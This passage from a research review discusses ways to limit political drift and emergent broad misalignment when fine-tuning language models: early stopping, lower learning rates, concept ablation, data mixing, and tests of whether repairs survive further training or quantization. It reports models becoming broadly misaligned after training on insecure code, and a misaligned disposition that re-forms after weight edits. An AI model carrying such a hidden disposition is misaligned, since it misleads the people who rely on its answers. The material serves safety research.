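There is better evidence that stopping training early preserves what the model learned from the task, though this evidence doesn't cover politics. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code, then looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, these copies had learned 75% to 100% of the task, and five had learned at least 90%. OpenAI doesn't provide such copies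 for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate to 0.03 times the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Whether a model counts as "not significantly more misaligned" depends partly on the size of the test, since later, worse copies would pass a smaller one. The method was also less reliable after medical training, where it avoided the side effect of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Schreiber and Goldstein found side effects harder to separate from the training subject when the two were closer in meaning, so two political issues may also be hard to separate.

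Limited evidence from Gemma points the same way for political drift. When Gemma was trained on the economics data for four passes instead of eight, its drift in open answers was 90% as large after right-leaning training and 84% as large after left-leaning training. On forced choices, it was 69% and 84% as large. Most of the drift had apparently appeared by the halfway point, but these were separate runs with one seed, and Graham and colleagues don't report how much of the stance the model had learned in the shorter runs.

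Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes a model learn its task without relying on chosen concepts. Researchers look for interpretable directions in the activations, decide which ones are unwanted, and project them out at every training step. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut broad misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters, with a better balance between learning the task and avoiding the side effect than earlier methods. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to train a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into more readable features) for each model, and a person has to interpret the features.

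For a political model, the blocked concepts would be signs of general partisanship, and the model would have to learn its position on guns without them. This could fail if the position depends on the same concepts. In a similar experiment, Nadaf found directions in Qwen2.5-14B that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and projected them out of the activations throughout training. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach also disappeared, which puts the result at the same point as the original model on a plot of residual drift against retention.

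InhibitFT, which freezes neurons instead of blocking concepts, kept the political stance but left most of the drift.

The table lists the results that can be expressed as fractions. Only the first four rows concern political drift, and the settings differ too much to rank the results.

| Remedy | Setting | Trained behaviour kept | Side effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 | About 90% | About 20% |
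| Examples in the prompt | Left-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 | About 80% | About 75% |
| Mixing in generic data | Right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 | Not reported | 14% |
| Mixing in generic data | Left-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 | Not reported | 51% |
| Stopping early | Insecure code, open models | 93% on average | Not significant |
| Lower learning rate | Insecure code, GPT-4o | 98% | 24% |
| Blocking persona directions | Broad misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | None | None |
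| Diluting with a harmless adapter (λ = 0.2) | Bad medical advice, Qwen and Llama | About 70% | 44% to 55% |

The comparison should include the work each method takes as well as the curve. Building an ideology vector from four issues takes at least eight extra training runs and eight carefully matched datasets, while mixing takes one run and data that is easy to find. For a developer who can retrain, a weight repair is worth the extra work only if it clearly leaves less drift than mixing at the same retention. For someone who has the finished model but not its training data, the repair must beat merging and prompting instead.

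### Whether a repair lasts

People often fine-tune a model again after receiving it, which can bring back an old behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to make their answers shorter. The edit cut the average brief answer from 108 tokens (words or word fragments) to 61. They then trained all of the models' weights on a general instruction dataset, which they had not picked to counteract the edit.

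Three Llama models kept the whole effect of the edit after the training. Qwen3-14B kept only 29% of it, although its answers were so short to begin with that this amounted to about ten tokens. SOLAR-10.7B's answers went from 72 tokens back to 128, about the same length as before the edit. Yet the training restored no more than about 0.1% of what the edit had changed along the brevity direction in any of the five models, so the longer answers in the models that reverted came from changes outside that direction.

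How much of an edit's effect survived later training depended on the training data. A second edit, which suppressed a habit the models had learned in safety training, lost 69% of its effect on average, even though only about 0.1% of the examples in the dataset directly encouraged that habit. After reinforcement learning on different data, which opposed the edit less directly, the models kept nearly all of the effect.

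Political drift could return in the same way after a repair. The model can still write as a conservative, and a few slanted answers in a later dataset might be enough to make it do so by default again. Checking that the weights still have no component along v would not reveal this, so someone has to ask the model the political questions again.

Nadaf's results raise the possibility that the repair will fail even without new training. The misaligned disposition survived three weight edits made after fine-tuning. After the sharpest edit, about 97% of the activation pattern that carried the disposition had re-formed inside the directions the edit had cleared. These results cover only one model and one kind of behaviour, but the projection repair also relies on clearing a direction.

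To test durability, the tester would train the original, fine-tuned and repaired models on the same harmless instruction data, then measure retention and residual drift again. The retrained original would be the new reference point, because ordinary training may itself cause some drift. A second round could use slanted answers on an issue unrelated to guns. If the repaired model drifts faster than the original under the same training, the repair only hid the drift.

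Prevention methods also need to be tested with adversarial prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein did this, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 performed about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

The tester should also check the model in the form people will run. Many users quantize a model, which means compressing it by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Glass and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization restored knowledge that researchers had trained a model to forget. A political repair may change each weight by less than one rounding step, so quantization could undo some of it.

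### Restoration and neutrality

Even a perfect repair only restores the model's original views, which are often left of centre. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a left-leaning bias that grows with a model's size and varies with the language of the questions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also reports that larger models are further towards the libertarian left, based on tests of seven open models in 14 languages. A critic could fairly object that repairing a rightward drift in such a model restores an earlier bias.

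Graham and colleagues found that the original GPT-4.1 answered OpinionsQA survey questions more like Democrats than Republicans, and that right-leaning training nearly closed that gap. By this measure, the drift made the model more balanced, so undoing it would reduce that balance. But the right-trained model also produced extreme views about ethnic groups without being asked for them, so a balanced score on OpinionsQA is poor evidence of neutrality.

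A repair is meant only to undo a change nobody asked for. The developer wanted to change one position, so the original model is the natural reference for everything else. Its answers are on record, and anyone can check whether the repaired model matches them. No such record exists for the political centre, which differs between countries and changes over time. An engineer who aimed for the centre would have to choose a position on every issue, and those choices would be political in a way that restoring the original is not.

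This reply holds only if developers apply repairs evenly. A company that removed rightward drift but not leftward drift would move its models left over time, even if every repair worked exactly as claimed. A successful repair also doesn't justify advertising the model as neutral.

A developer who wants an even-handed model can pursue that as a separate goal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers on matching topics from opposite political sides. One measure checks whether the tone and framing are alike, and the other checks whether the model engages with both sides in the same depth. They then use reinforcement learning to reward consistency, which substantially reduced the bias and kept the models helpful overall. Because the measures compare the two sides with each other, nobody has to decide where the political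 centre is first.

The two goals can conflict on the target issue. A model trained to oppose gun limits is supposed to treat the two sides of that debate differently, and consistency training on gun questions would weaken that stance. The developer would have to leave those questions out and, because consistency training is further training, measure retention and residual drift again afterwards.
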